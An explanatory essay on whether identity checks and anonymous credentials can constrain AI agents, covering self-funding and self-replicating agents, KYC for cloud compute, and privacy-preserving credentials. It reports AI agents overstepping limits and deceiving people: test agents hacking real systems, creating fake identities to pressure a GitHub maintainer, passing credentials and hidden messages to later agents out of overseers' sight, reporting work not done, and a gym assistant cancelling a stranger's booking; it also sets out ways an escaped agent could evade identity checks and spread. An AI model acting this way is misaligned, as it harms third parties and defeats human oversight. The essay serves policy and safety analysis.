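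The paper describes agents' limited ability to do paid work as a major obstacle. It cites the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. But Qu and colleagues point out that an agent needs to make a profit only in a narrow line of work or only some of the time, and that falling costs widen the range of profitable work.

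Getting paid is a separate problem for an agent. The blog agent earned its money through a platform, and freelance sites commonly require a verified person and a way to pay them. Qu and colleagues recognise that an account tied to an identity is a weak point at the second level, because closing it can disable an agent that still has money. An agent can avoid using such an account by trading cryptocurrency or running a cryptocurrency scam, which is one reason they worry that an agent trying to support itself could drift into crime.

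They also answer the argument that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents. They say central control "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread across companies and countries. This is a sensible reply to the claim that self-funding agents are impossible, but a regulator would still gain a lot from making them rare, slow and poor.

### Buying from sellers who want a name

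The traveller's agent could hold $400 in USDC and still fail to buy the flight. Many airlines don't accept stablecoins, and those that do still need a passenger's name. The name requirement isn't an obstacle for the traveller, who is a real person and can provide one.

An uncontrolled agent may need a phone number, a payment card or an account on a freelance site, and each can involve an identity check. It could buy a stolen identity or a ready-made account, as human criminals do, or pay someone to make the purchase. Qu and colleagues mention a site, RentaHuman, where agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world.

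An agent paying in cryptocurrency still needs an identity in these cases, but it can pay to use someone else's. A verified account costs a few hundred dollars, which is a small expense for an agent with $50,000 but more than one earning $2.50 a month could afford. Hiring a person also gives investigators someone to question, although that person may know nothing about the agent.

An agent can buy some of what it needs without an intermediary. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and report that some cloud companies are starting to accept it for computing power.

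## Would identity checks stop an agent that no one controls?

An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can pay without giving a name, but it still has to find someone who will sell to it. To keep running without a person's help, it needs computing power, access to a model, and money to pay for both. Cloud companies, AI developers and banks normally supply these through accounts, so each of them could in principle refuse a customer that can't show identification.

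A person could release such an agent on purpose, or it could escape from the company that runs it. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, an essay from May 2024, describes the agent then opening a cloud account, paying for a machine, installing its model there and starting a copy, which can do the same. Researchers call this autonomous replication. The danger comes partly from what each copy does, such as fraud, and partly from the number of copies, because stopping one leaves the others running.

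### A simulated identity check

*RepliBench*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the skills this would take. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money and computing power, copying the model to new machines, and keeping control of those machines.

In April 2025 AISI reported results for seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds 7% of the time scores above 50%. Nine failed attempts to set up a server may not hold an agent back, but a bank or cloud company can block an applicant who fails an identity check nine times.

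Models did well at renting computers. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose machines of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. One task was to sign up for Amazon's cloud service using simulated email and text-message codes.

The models did much worse on the identity check, which required a picture of an invented identity card and a matching selfie that would satisfy a simple know-your-customer system. Every model failed, and some of the cards were crude drawings. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using banks without human help.

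That result is now more than 18 months old. AISI expected scores on the task to improve substantially, because image generators had advanced since it ran the test. US government trials showed that forged documents also get past some of the commercial checkers available to banks.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The 11 families cover weights, computing power, copying and staying on a machine, but not obtaining money, where a bank's identity check would matter most. The rise may therefore be weak evidence of whether models have learned to pass such a check.

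AISI thought models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions. It had simplified the tasks and tested them separately, whereas a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages, it would pass all four only 13% of the time. The simulated cloud companies and payment firms also can't reproduce what real ones do after sign-up, such as watching for odd spending or responding to complaints.

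Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Some models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others stopped early or reported work they had not done. The identity task also tested only forgery. Human criminals often do better by buying or borrowing a real person's account, and an agent with money could try that too.

### Illicit income and sellers who ask little

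In a 2024 analysis of the threat of "rogue replication", METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued that identity checks are not a decisive barrier. Online fraud already pays people well, so a capable agent could fund itself through crime. Many firms rent out graphics processors, the chips that AI models run on, and the agent needs to find only one that doesn't check its customers. It could also pay people to buy the hardware.

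One critic who replied to the 2024 essay thought the threat was overrated for models of roughly human ability. The critic expected such agents to operate at the fringes of society while people kept trying to find them and shut them down. Once they were spending large sums, they would also have to fool law enforcement. The critic worried more about the millions of models that people deploy deliberately, some of which do very sensitive work.

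Another reply was that companies will run similar agents for profit, and competition among them will push the price of AI services down towards the cost of computing. An uncontrolled agent selling honest work would then have almost nothing left after paying for computing, so even a small extra cost for a new identity could leave it unable to cover its costs. This argument does not apply to crime, because ordinary companies do not compete for the proceeds.

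METR and the critics are largely answering different questions. METR is probably right that identity checks could not keep such agents out altogether, since one careless seller is enough to let them in. The critics are mostly discussing how large a population of agents could grow, which could depend a lot on the price of an account and the records it leaves.

A human fraudster's account must earn more than it cost before the service closes it. Similarly, if every copy of an agent needs its own account, the number of copies grows only if the average copy earns enough to buy its successor's account before losing its own. The table shows how long that takes for two agents after they pay rent, using the same account prices as for human fraudsters. The first resembles the blog-writing agent that Qu and colleagues describe, which would have about $32 a week left after paying for its model. The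 second is a hypothetical agent that clears $100 a day from fraud.

| Price of a new account | Blog-writing agent | Fraudulent agent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (phone code only) | 80 minutes | 4 minutes |
| $300 (verified account) | 66 days | 3 days |
| $3,000 (ten times that price) | 1.8 years | 30 days |

A phone code would not stop either agent. A $300 account would probably stop the blog writer from multiplying, because a provider would have more than two months to notice a problem. The fraudulent agent needs only three days, so the provider has to catch it quickly or make accounts much more expensive.

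Ten copies sharing one account would need a tenth of the time, but closing that account would stop all ten. The figures also apply only to an agent that has to rent its machines, since one that gets them some other way doesn't have this cost.

### Identity checks for rented computers

If an agent rents its computing power, cloud companies are the natural place for a check. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government make sure these companies know their customers. The government would set a threshold of computing power, adjust it over time, and require providers to keep records and report high-risk customers. It would also build its own capacity to run the scheme and seek agreement with other countries.

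Egan and Heim designed the threshold to catch only developers of the most advanced models, and an uncontrolled agent would fall far below it. One capable model that anyone can download runs on a single graphics processor, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. A thousand copies at $1.50 an hour would cost $36,000 a day. A provider would notice a new customer spending that much, but if the copies were spread across a thousand accounts, each account would spend $36 a day and look like a student or small company.

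Lowering the threshold would cover those small customers, but it would also mean checking the identity of nearly everyone who rents a processor. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their scheme would not address every risk from AI.

The US Commerce Department took up part of the idea on 29 January 2024, when it announced a proposed rule, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The rule would require cloud companies to keep track of all their customers' identities and verify those of foreign customers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024). They would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers ran a customer identification programme, and report some transactions involving large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks.

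This proposal suits the problem better in one respect, because the identity checks would not depend on how much computing a customer buys. However, companies would have to verify only foreign customers. An agent that signed up under an American name might only have to supply details that nobody verified, depending on how each company decided who was foreign. The rule would also apply only to US providers and resellers of their services, so it would not cover METR's careless seller in another country.

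The Commerce Department took comments on its proposed rule until 29 April 2024. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the rule, still listed it as a proposal. The rule rested on executive orders from January 2021 and October 2023, and President Trump revoked the later one in January 2025, which weakened the political basis for part of the rule. Egan and Heim's broader scheme also remains a proposal.

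Cloud companies may check customers even when the law doesn't require it, because they want to be paid and to avoid hosting criminals. But a company that takes payment in advance has less reason to care who the customer is, and it doesn't have to run the same checks as its competitors.

### Machines that an agent does not rent

An agent that breaks into somebody else's computer needs no account there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested this at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities. They built servers with a known weakness in each, then told each agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy working.

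The results below are for four of the tested models. Anyone can download the two Qwen models. Claude and GPT run only on their developers' servers, so agents using them copied a Qwen model instead.

| Model running the agent | Runs | Refused | Produced a working copy | Success when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
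| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |

The headline rates leave out refusals. That is reasonable for measuring ability, particularly since people can train refusals out of a downloadable model. But with refusals counted, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in only 7% of its runs. Success rates have risen quickly, though. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its runs, and its successor Opus 4.6 reached 81% nine months later.

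In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, one after another. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The researchers had obtained those machines from cloud providers, so each one had a human customer. If an agent did this to strangers' servers, the cloud company's records would name the victim, and even a flawless identity check at sign-up would not help find the agent's controller, if it had one.

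Air and colleagues acknowledge that their test was much easier than the real world. Each server had a single simple flaw, no defences around it, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. The agent was also given its target, whereas in reality it would have to find machines that are both vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. Such machines are still rare among those reachable from the internet, and the researchers consider finding them the likely bottleneck.

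Even so, detection may be slow. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes each time, while Air and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of ten days for the typical company to detect an intruder.

Processors may not remain a bottleneck either. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, looked at cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. They found that one small model could get itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters (a measure of size) could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

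Anthropic's tests were simplified, with some security steps removed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The company expects self-copying agents to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days, but there would be no central account or company to shut off. It advises hardening devices and preparing for a world in which these agents "are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

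An agent that is able to replicate may not try to. When AISI published its trends report, it had found no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting it. But in an experiment that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when researchers put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a cluster of machines. A person who wants to release an agent can also tell it to copy itself, as Air and colleagues did.

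### Who may use the strongest models

An agent that calls a model hosted by the model's developer is more vulnerable than one that carries its own. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on such agents, points out that they can copy themselves without copying any model weights. The files that make an agent distinctive hold its instructions and memory and total about 50 kilobytes, and a copy of them elsewhere can call the same model. Copying is therefore very easy, but every copy depends on an account with the developer or a reseller. The developer can look for unusual use and close the account, even without knowing who opened it.

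Developers can also check customers before letting them use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model able to find more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks that people thought secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. By November it had divided access between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which its announcement describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

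The Council on Foreign Relations also reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. An email address and a card number don't show a person's nationality, so a developer needs something close to a bank's identity check to obey such an order, and that check has the same weaknesses as a bank's.

Vetting clearly helps against hostile agents, because a fraudster who wants the strongest cyber model has to pose as a security firm, which takes more work than opening an ordinary account. It helps less against an agent that escapes control, because the customer may be genuine. For example, as a trusted testing partner, AISI can use models with the developer's cyber filters switched off, and in July agents it was testing under those conditions targeted strangers.

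Models that anyone can download also limit the value of vetting, because no developer sees who runs them. AISI's trends report, using data from 2025, put these models four to eight months behind the best closed models in general ability. On that estimate, vetting delays wide access to a given level of ability by less than a year. The delay is still useful because companies can use it to fix the flaws that the vetted model finds.

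### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed several cases in which agents had reached outside systems during tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the most detailed disclosure, and the agents it describes did have to deal with accounts. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

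In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It then created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the accounts imitated real people and that the agent used a second account to vouch for itself. The agent also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

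Signing up for an account was therefore no barrier. An identity document check might have been one, since the agent would have had to forge or borrow an identity for each account and had been in the exercise for only a few days. But every programmer who contributes to a free project would have had to pass the same check. In this case, the maintainer read the code and refused it. AISI's security team noticed traffic leaving through an anonymity network and stopped all the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem.

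AISI urges caution in interpreting these results. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that the people were real.

Account checks do little against agents that share passwords and tokens. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that OpenAI's agents spent weeks exploiting the company's testing systems before hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They left messages where later agents could find them, and passed on credentials, strategies and ways of exploiting flaws. OpenAI's researchers once wiped this message board without knowing it existed, and within two days the agents found another way to communicate.

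Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet, so the agents didn't need to break out. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. They could reach the internet without signing up or paying for anything.

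In a smaller incident outside any laboratory, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the gym's booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and used this to remove a stranger. Checking the man's passport would not have prevented this, because he was the real customer and the agent was acting for him. The gym had failed to limit what a customer's account could do.

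None of these agents had to support itself. AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the computers, models and electricity, and the man at the gym had his own subscription and account. The incidents therefore don't test whether a bank's or cloud company's identity check would stop an agent that had to pay for itself. They are better evidence of what an agent can do when someone else pays, and of how much depends on that person being able to switch it off. AISI could end its incident within an hour because it controlled the machines. To stop an agent running on stolen servers, someone would first have to find all the servers.

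## What do identity checks reveal about people, and can credentials reveal less?

An identity check does little against an agent running on a stolen server, but it collects data about every ordinary customer who goes through it. When the traveller's agent books the flight to Denver, several companies end up with records of the traveller, and some can link those records to what the traveller does elsewhere.

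| Check | What it collects | Who can link it to the traveller's other activity |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural detection | Typing, scrolling and pointer movements, browser details, network address | A bot-detection company whose scripts run on many sites |
| Request signature | The operator's name, the page and the time | The operator, which sees every site the agent visits |
| Login or token | The account, the agent and its permissions | The airline, across all the traveller's bookings |
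| Identity document | Name, date of birth, address, document number, face | Any two firms that hold a copy |
| Purchase mandate | The items, price limit, payee and card | The card or wallet company, across all the shops the traveller uses |

Behaviour logs contain no name but can still single someone out. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts, each halving the remaining candidates, can pick one person out of 8 billion, and the script in *FP-Agent* recorded 418 browser features. Many of those features overlap or are the same on most computers, so they identify people less precisely than 418 independent, varied features would. Still, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that sites can sometimes recognise a person across the web by their browser, and that reusing an email address or phone number makes this easier.

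An airline that checks a request signature usually learns only that the agent came from a company such as OpenAI. But an engineer who runs an agent at home and signs its requests under a personal domain shows that same domain to every site.

### The Discord leak

Identity documents can do serious harm if they leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had stolen data about users who had contacted its support or safety teams. Discord estimated that the hackers may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, according to The Record's *Discord says 70,000 users had government IDs exposed in third-party breach*. It rejected the hackers' own figures as part of an extortion attempt. The stolen data also included names, email addresses, network addresses and some credit card data, PC Gamer reported.

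The hackers broke into 5CA, a Discord contractor, rather than Discord itself, according to Fortune (2026). 5CA used the photos to review users' appeals about their age. It needed to know only each user's age, but it held a document that also showed their name, ID number and face. Users can't replace a leaked face the way they can a leaked password. Criminals also buy identity packs containing scans of genuine documents to get past checks at banks, so a leak at one firm can weaken checks at another.

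Keeping documents for less time reduces how many a vendor holds at once. Fortune reports that Discord later ran a small test with another vendor, Persona, which could store what users submitted for up to seven days. A vendor that receives 1,000 documents a day and deletes each one after a week holds 7,000 at any time, while one that keeps them for a year holds 365,000. Users still have to trust the vendor to delete them.

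### How an anonymous credential works

An anonymous credential lets its holder prove a fact without showing who they are. Cryptographers proposed the idea in the 1980s. The traveller would need three pieces of cryptography to show a website that they are a real person with no other account there.

The first is blind issuance. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks the traveller's passport and records that it has been used to get a credential. It then signs the credential without seeing it. RSA signatures are one way to do this. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. Every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by *N*. The issuer signs a number *m* by raising it to the power *d*, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power *e*, which gives *m* again.

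With unrealistically small numbers (*N* = 33, *e* = 3, *d* = 7), the exchange goes like this:

1. The traveller picks a secret number, 5, and a random disguise, 2. They send the issuer 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7.
2. The issuer signs the 7. Its signature is 7⁷, which leaves 28.
3. The traveller removes the disguise by dividing by 2 and gets 14.
4. A website later receives 5 and 14. It works out 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine.

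The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the website saw 5 and 14. Any number the traveller could have started with could have been disguised as 7, so the issuer can't work out which one it signed, however powerful its computers. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

A traveller who showed 5 and 14 to two websites would let them match the visits. The second piece, a zero-knowledge proof, avoids this because the traveller proves that they hold a valid credential without showing it. In one simple version, the traveller has a secret *x*, and everyone knows *y* = *g*ˣ, where *g* is a fixed public number and the arithmetic again keeps only remainders. The traveller picks a random *k* and sends *t* = *g*ᵏ. The website replies with a random number *c*, and the traveller answers with *s* = *k* + *c* × *x*. The website then checks that

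*g*ˢ = *t* × *y*ᶜ.

Someone who doesn't know *x* could choose *t* to work for one guessed value of *c*, but would almost certainly fail when the website picked a different one. The website learns nothing about *x* because the random *k* hides it. This version does reveal *y*, which could identify the traveller. Credential systems therefore use more elaborate proofs that the traveller's secret matches one of the keys on the issuer's list, without revealing which one.

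So far, nothing prevents the traveller from opening a thousand accounts. The third piece is a separate pseudonym for each service. The traveller's phone feeds the secret and the service's name into a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

pseudonym = *F*(secret, service name).

The phone also proves that it computed the pseudonym from the secret behind a valid credential. A second attempt at the same service produces the same pseudonym, so the service can detect it. Another service gets an unrelated number, so the two services can't find a match by comparing their lists. The secret has to be long and random. If it were a nine-digit passport number, a service could compute the pseudonym for all one billion possible numbers and see which one matches the traveller's.

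Careless record-keeping can undo this protection. If the issuer records that it enrolled the traveller at 10:02 and a new key appears on the public list at the same time, it can link the key to the traveller. An anonymous credential also doesn't hide anything else the traveller gives a site, such as an email address. The airline needs the passenger's name, so the credential would add little anonymity at checkout. It would be more useful for searching fares, joining a queue for sale tickets or posting a review.

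### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues, from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, proposed personhood credentials, of which an issuer may give each person only one. It must not be possible to trace or link a holder's activity, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The proposal relied on AI in 2024 being unable to pass as a person offline or forge advanced cryptography.

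An issuer has three main ways to check that a person is new. It can rely on existing documents, measure a part of the body, or ask people it already trusts to vouch for the newcomer. Vouching is weak at catching duplicates, because someone with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

A service could then ban someone without knowing their name, because the same pseudonym would turn up if they tried to register again. Adler and colleagues would also let people use the credential to vouch for agents. In one of their scenarios, a marketplace has trouble with AI assistants whose supposed owners may not exist. With credentials, the marketplace can see that a real person has vouched for each assistant, and can suspend that person's credential there if they don't deal with any harm the assistant causes. The airline could similarly cap booking requests from one person's agents,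 which it can't do with an operator's signature.

Some proponents expect credentials to work even if showing them is voluntary. People with honest agents would want to show their credentials, so a missing one would start to look suspicious. That reasoning assumes that nearly all honest people can get a credential and are willing to use it, but many can't get one.

### Hiding the operator from the site

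Web Bot Auth gives each site the operator's name, so a site can single out any operator it dislikes. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an early Internet draft from July, proposes a design that would let sites recognise vetted bots without giving them this power. An operator registers with an "anchor", an organisation that vets operators against a published policy, which might require a registered company or a $100 payment.

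1. The anchor signs an endorsement, which the agent can use at any number of sites.
2. On its first visit to a site, the agent proves in zero knowledge that it has an endorsement from that anchor. It also sends a pseudonym computed for that site and the current period.
3. The site issues its own credential with a limit, say 1,000 requests a day.
4. The agent uses up this allowance, and the site can't tell which requests came from the same agent. If the agent tries to collect a second allowance in the same period, its pseudonym gives it away.

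The agent needs two credentials so that it has to make the proof in step 2 only once. That proof takes far more computation and data than the proofs in step 4.

The site can limit volume, but it can't block a particular operator or audit what that operator's agents have done, as Rescorla and Barnes intend. The pseudonym also changes with each period, so an agent that misbehaves gets a new allowance in the next one. A personhood credential with a lasting pseudonym would let the site keep that agent out.

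Operators could also cheat by swapping unused allowances. If one visits only airlines and another visits only hotels, each could double its limit. If registration is cheap, an operator could simply register many times. The draft warns that it has not had significant security analysis. It also notes that the underlying protocol seems to leave the site's name out of the pseudonym, which might prevent an agent from using the same endorsement at a second site.

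### The EU's digital identity wallet

A 2024 EU regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that stores documents such as an identity card or driving licence, by 24 December 2026. People will be free not to use it. Practically no country will meet the deadline, according to a Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). The European Commission is still working on the certification requirements. In September, only three of the 27 countries had delivered a wallet, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported. *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reported that Romania had just launched one.

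The regulation says that the wallet's technical design must not let issuers or anyone else obtain data for tracking people. The design must also enable methods that prevent a person's uses of the wallet from being linked when a service doesn't need to know who they are. *Enabling Anonymous Credentials for Digital Identity Wallets* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) explains why the first version falls short. The state signs each credential with an ordinary digital signature, which is the same every time the holder shows it and so works like a serial number. To address this, the state issues credentials in batches, each with a different signature, and the wallet shows each one only once. However, an issuer that keeps a list of the signatures can still recognise them.

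| Who compares records | One ordinary credential | Batch of single-use credentials | Anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shops | They can link the visits | They can't | They can't |
| A shop and the issuer | They can name the person | They can still name the person | They can't |

The table covers only what the credential reveals, in cases such as an age check where the shop doesn't ask for a name.

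Bormann and Lehmann give two reasons why the wallet doesn't use anonymous credentials yet. The most sensitive uses require cryptography from an EU list of agreed methods. The wallet must also tie the credential to a key in a secure chip, and those chips support only one common type of signature, for which zero-knowledge proofs are awkward. They roughly estimate that such a proof would take 0.4 seconds and up to 300 kilobytes, compared with 0.01 seconds and one kilobyte for a method that the chips don't support. Most people would probably accept a 0.4-second wait, so standards and approval look like bigger obstacles than speed. Two methods are being standardised for a second version of the wallet.

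Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). Rules limiting what data services may request could reduce the harm. Germany's interior ministry published a concept for a wallet that would let people use a pseudonym unless the law required identification. Each service would register the data it needs, and the wallet could block requests for more. The concept did not include zero-knowledge proofs.

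Bormann and Lehmann expect anonymous credentials to matter most for checks such as proof of age, since a bank must know its customer's full identity anyway. Proof of age was also all Discord needed from the users who appealed.

### World ID

World ID is the largest working system of this kind. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project, which was originally called Worldcoin. A person looks into a sphere called an Orb, which photographs their face and irises to check that they are a unique human. The person's phone holds a secret random number. If the check succeeds, the project adds a hash of that number to a public list, according to the *User Terms And Conditions* of Tools for Humanity, the company behind the Orb. Nobody can recover the number from the hash. The person can then prove from their phone that they are on the list.

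The system must compare each new iris with all the earlier ones. To avoid keeping a database of irises, it splits the data into random shares and gives them to different institutions, including universities, a little like splitting the number 12 into 45 and −33. One share alone reveals nothing about the iris, but the institutions can work out together whether a new iris matches an old one. The privacy protection fails if the institutions secretly combine their shares.

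In February 2026 World had nearly 40 million app users and more than 17 million verified people, according to Biometric Update. The verified total was up from about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, but was only about 0.2% of the world's population. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that in October 2026 World began offering all of Zoom's business customers a badge to show that a person on a video call is human. The software compares the Orb's photo with a live selfie and with frames from the call. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World also offers banks a way to verify AI agents, though Torpey notes that it named no bank as a customer.

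Regulators have repeatedly objected to World. The table draws on Torpey's account, JURIST's *Spain High Court reaffirms data protection agency’s decision to temporarily halt Worldcoin* (2024), Biometric Update's *World does not comply with GDPR, says German regulator*, and PPC Land's coverage of Spain's latest warning.

| Date | Authority | What it did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Spain's data protection agency | Halted operations temporarily, with a court's backing | Complaints about minors' data, and consent that was uninformed and could not be withdrawn |
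| May 2024 | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | Ordered World to stop scanning | Collecting face and iris images was "unnecessary and excessive" |
| December 2024 | Bavaria's data protection office | Found that World broke EU data law | "Fundamental data protection risks" for many people |
| May 2025 | Kenya's High Court | Ordered World to delete Kenyans' biometric data | World had induced consent by giving out its cryptocurrency |
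| October 2025 | The Philippines' privacy commission | Ordered World to stop | Token payments were "undue influence" |
| Early 2026 | Spain's data protection agency | Warned World before a relaunch, without a penalty | Risk of breaking EU data law |

Kenya's data commissioner has since confirmed that World deleted the data, according to OECD's *Worldcoin Ordered to Delete Biometric Data Collected from Kenyans* (2026).

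Most of these objections concern enrolment. Better cryptography can't show whether someone who accepted tokens for an iris scan agreed freely. World told the Spanish agency that it had published the Orb's hardware design, given users control of their own data and begun splitting the iris data, but the agency still issued its warning, AEPD (2026), which quotes these claims.

The right to withdraw consent creates a harder problem for systems that limit people to one credential. If World deletes all data about a person's iris, that person can enrol again and get a second credential. If it keeps enough data to prevent this, the person hasn't fully withdrawn. Any such system has to keep some data about people who leave, though an issuer that relies on documents can keep a passport number instead of iris data.

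### Lending a credential to an agent

A personhood credential shows that an issuer once enrolled a real person, but not that the same person is using it now. The holder can lend it to an agent or rent it to a fraudster. Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, points out that an issuer has no guarantee of how a holder will use a credential.

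Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if services don't limit how often a person can use a credential. People would verify accounts and then hand them over to AI. With a limit of one account per credential, a farm needs more people as it grows. If a service accepts credentials from *j* issuers, then *M* people who lend their credentials can open at most *j* × *M* accounts there. Somebody who wants 10,000 accounts at a service that accepts three issuers needs 3,334 people. The money-mule network that recruited more than 15,000 people could have opened 45,000 accounts at such a service. As with bought bank accounts, the limit does little to stop a fraudster who needs only one.

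Unlinkable pseudonyms also make a rented credential more valuable. Whoever rents it can open an account at every service that accepts it, and the services can't discover that the same 3,334 people have signed up everywhere, whereas banks that check documents could compare their records.

To discourage lending, issuers can make credentials expire quickly, so that a farm has to keep paying its lenders. They can also tie the secret to a chip in the holder's phone, so that the lender has to hand over the phone or answer the prompts on it. Neither measure stops an agent that runs on the lender's own phone with the lender's help. World's Zoom badge lasts 24 hours by default after one check, and an employer can extend this to 30 days, so the badge doesn't show that the person is still there.

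Adler and colleagues accept that credential holders will delegate to agents, and they see accountability as the credential's purpose. On this view, the credential shows that somebody has put something scarce at risk, since a service can suspend the holder for what the agent does. This could help the airline share out ten cheap seats among ten people, but it wouldn't show whether the traveller agreed to pay $435. For that, the airline still needs a token or mandate that states the spending limit. Saavedra Martinez proposes a signed grant of this kind for use with digital credentials.

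### When the issuer is the danger

An issuer knows who has enrolled, even if it can't see where they use their credentials. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. A dishonest issuer could also invent people. Services learn only that a credential is valid, so they couldn't distinguish 1,000 invented holders from real ones. A public list like World's lets outsiders count the credentials but not check that each one belongs to a real person.

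An issuer can also break the anonymity it promises. Rescorla and Barnes describe how an anchor could sign each customer's endorsement with a different key. Every proof would look normal, but the key needed to check it would identify the customer. They suggest systems that let everyone confirm they are seeing the same keys. Even an honest anchor provides little anonymity if it has only five customers, because the site knows that each visit came from one of them.

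Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that people can go to another if one refuses them or they don't trust it, and no single body decides who counts as a person online. They also want issuers to store as little as possible and submit to audits. But each additional issuer weakens the limit, because a fraudster banned from a service that accepts five issuers can come back four times. With only one issuer, though, someone who broke a rule by accident might never get back in. Adler and colleagues think a small number of issuers is the best compromise, but they don't say how many.

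### Tracing harm

If an agent backed by a personhood credential cheats a seller on a marketplace, the site can suspend the person behind it but can't warn other sites, because they know that person by different pseudonyms. The seller can't sue, either. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a lawsuit needs a principal whom the victim can identify, and that their credential alone doesn't provide one. The site could do even less under Anonymous Bot Authentication, because those credentials would not show which operator's agent had cheated the seller.

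One reply is to ask for a name only where the stakes justify it. In the German concept, the law decides which services can require identification, so a bank would learn who the traveller is, while a review site would see a pseudonym. This works well when a service knows in advance that it is risky. The marketplace in the example might not know this, since most of its trades are harmless.

Another reply is to encrypt the name and decrypt it only under set legal conditions. The traveller's phone would encrypt the name so that only a designated authority could read it, attach the encrypted name to each transaction, and prove in zero knowledge that it matched the credential. The marketplace could store the encrypted name, and if the seller persuaded a court, the authority would decrypt that one record. To prevent any official from doing this alone, the designers could divide the decryption key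 among five bodies and require any three to cooperate.

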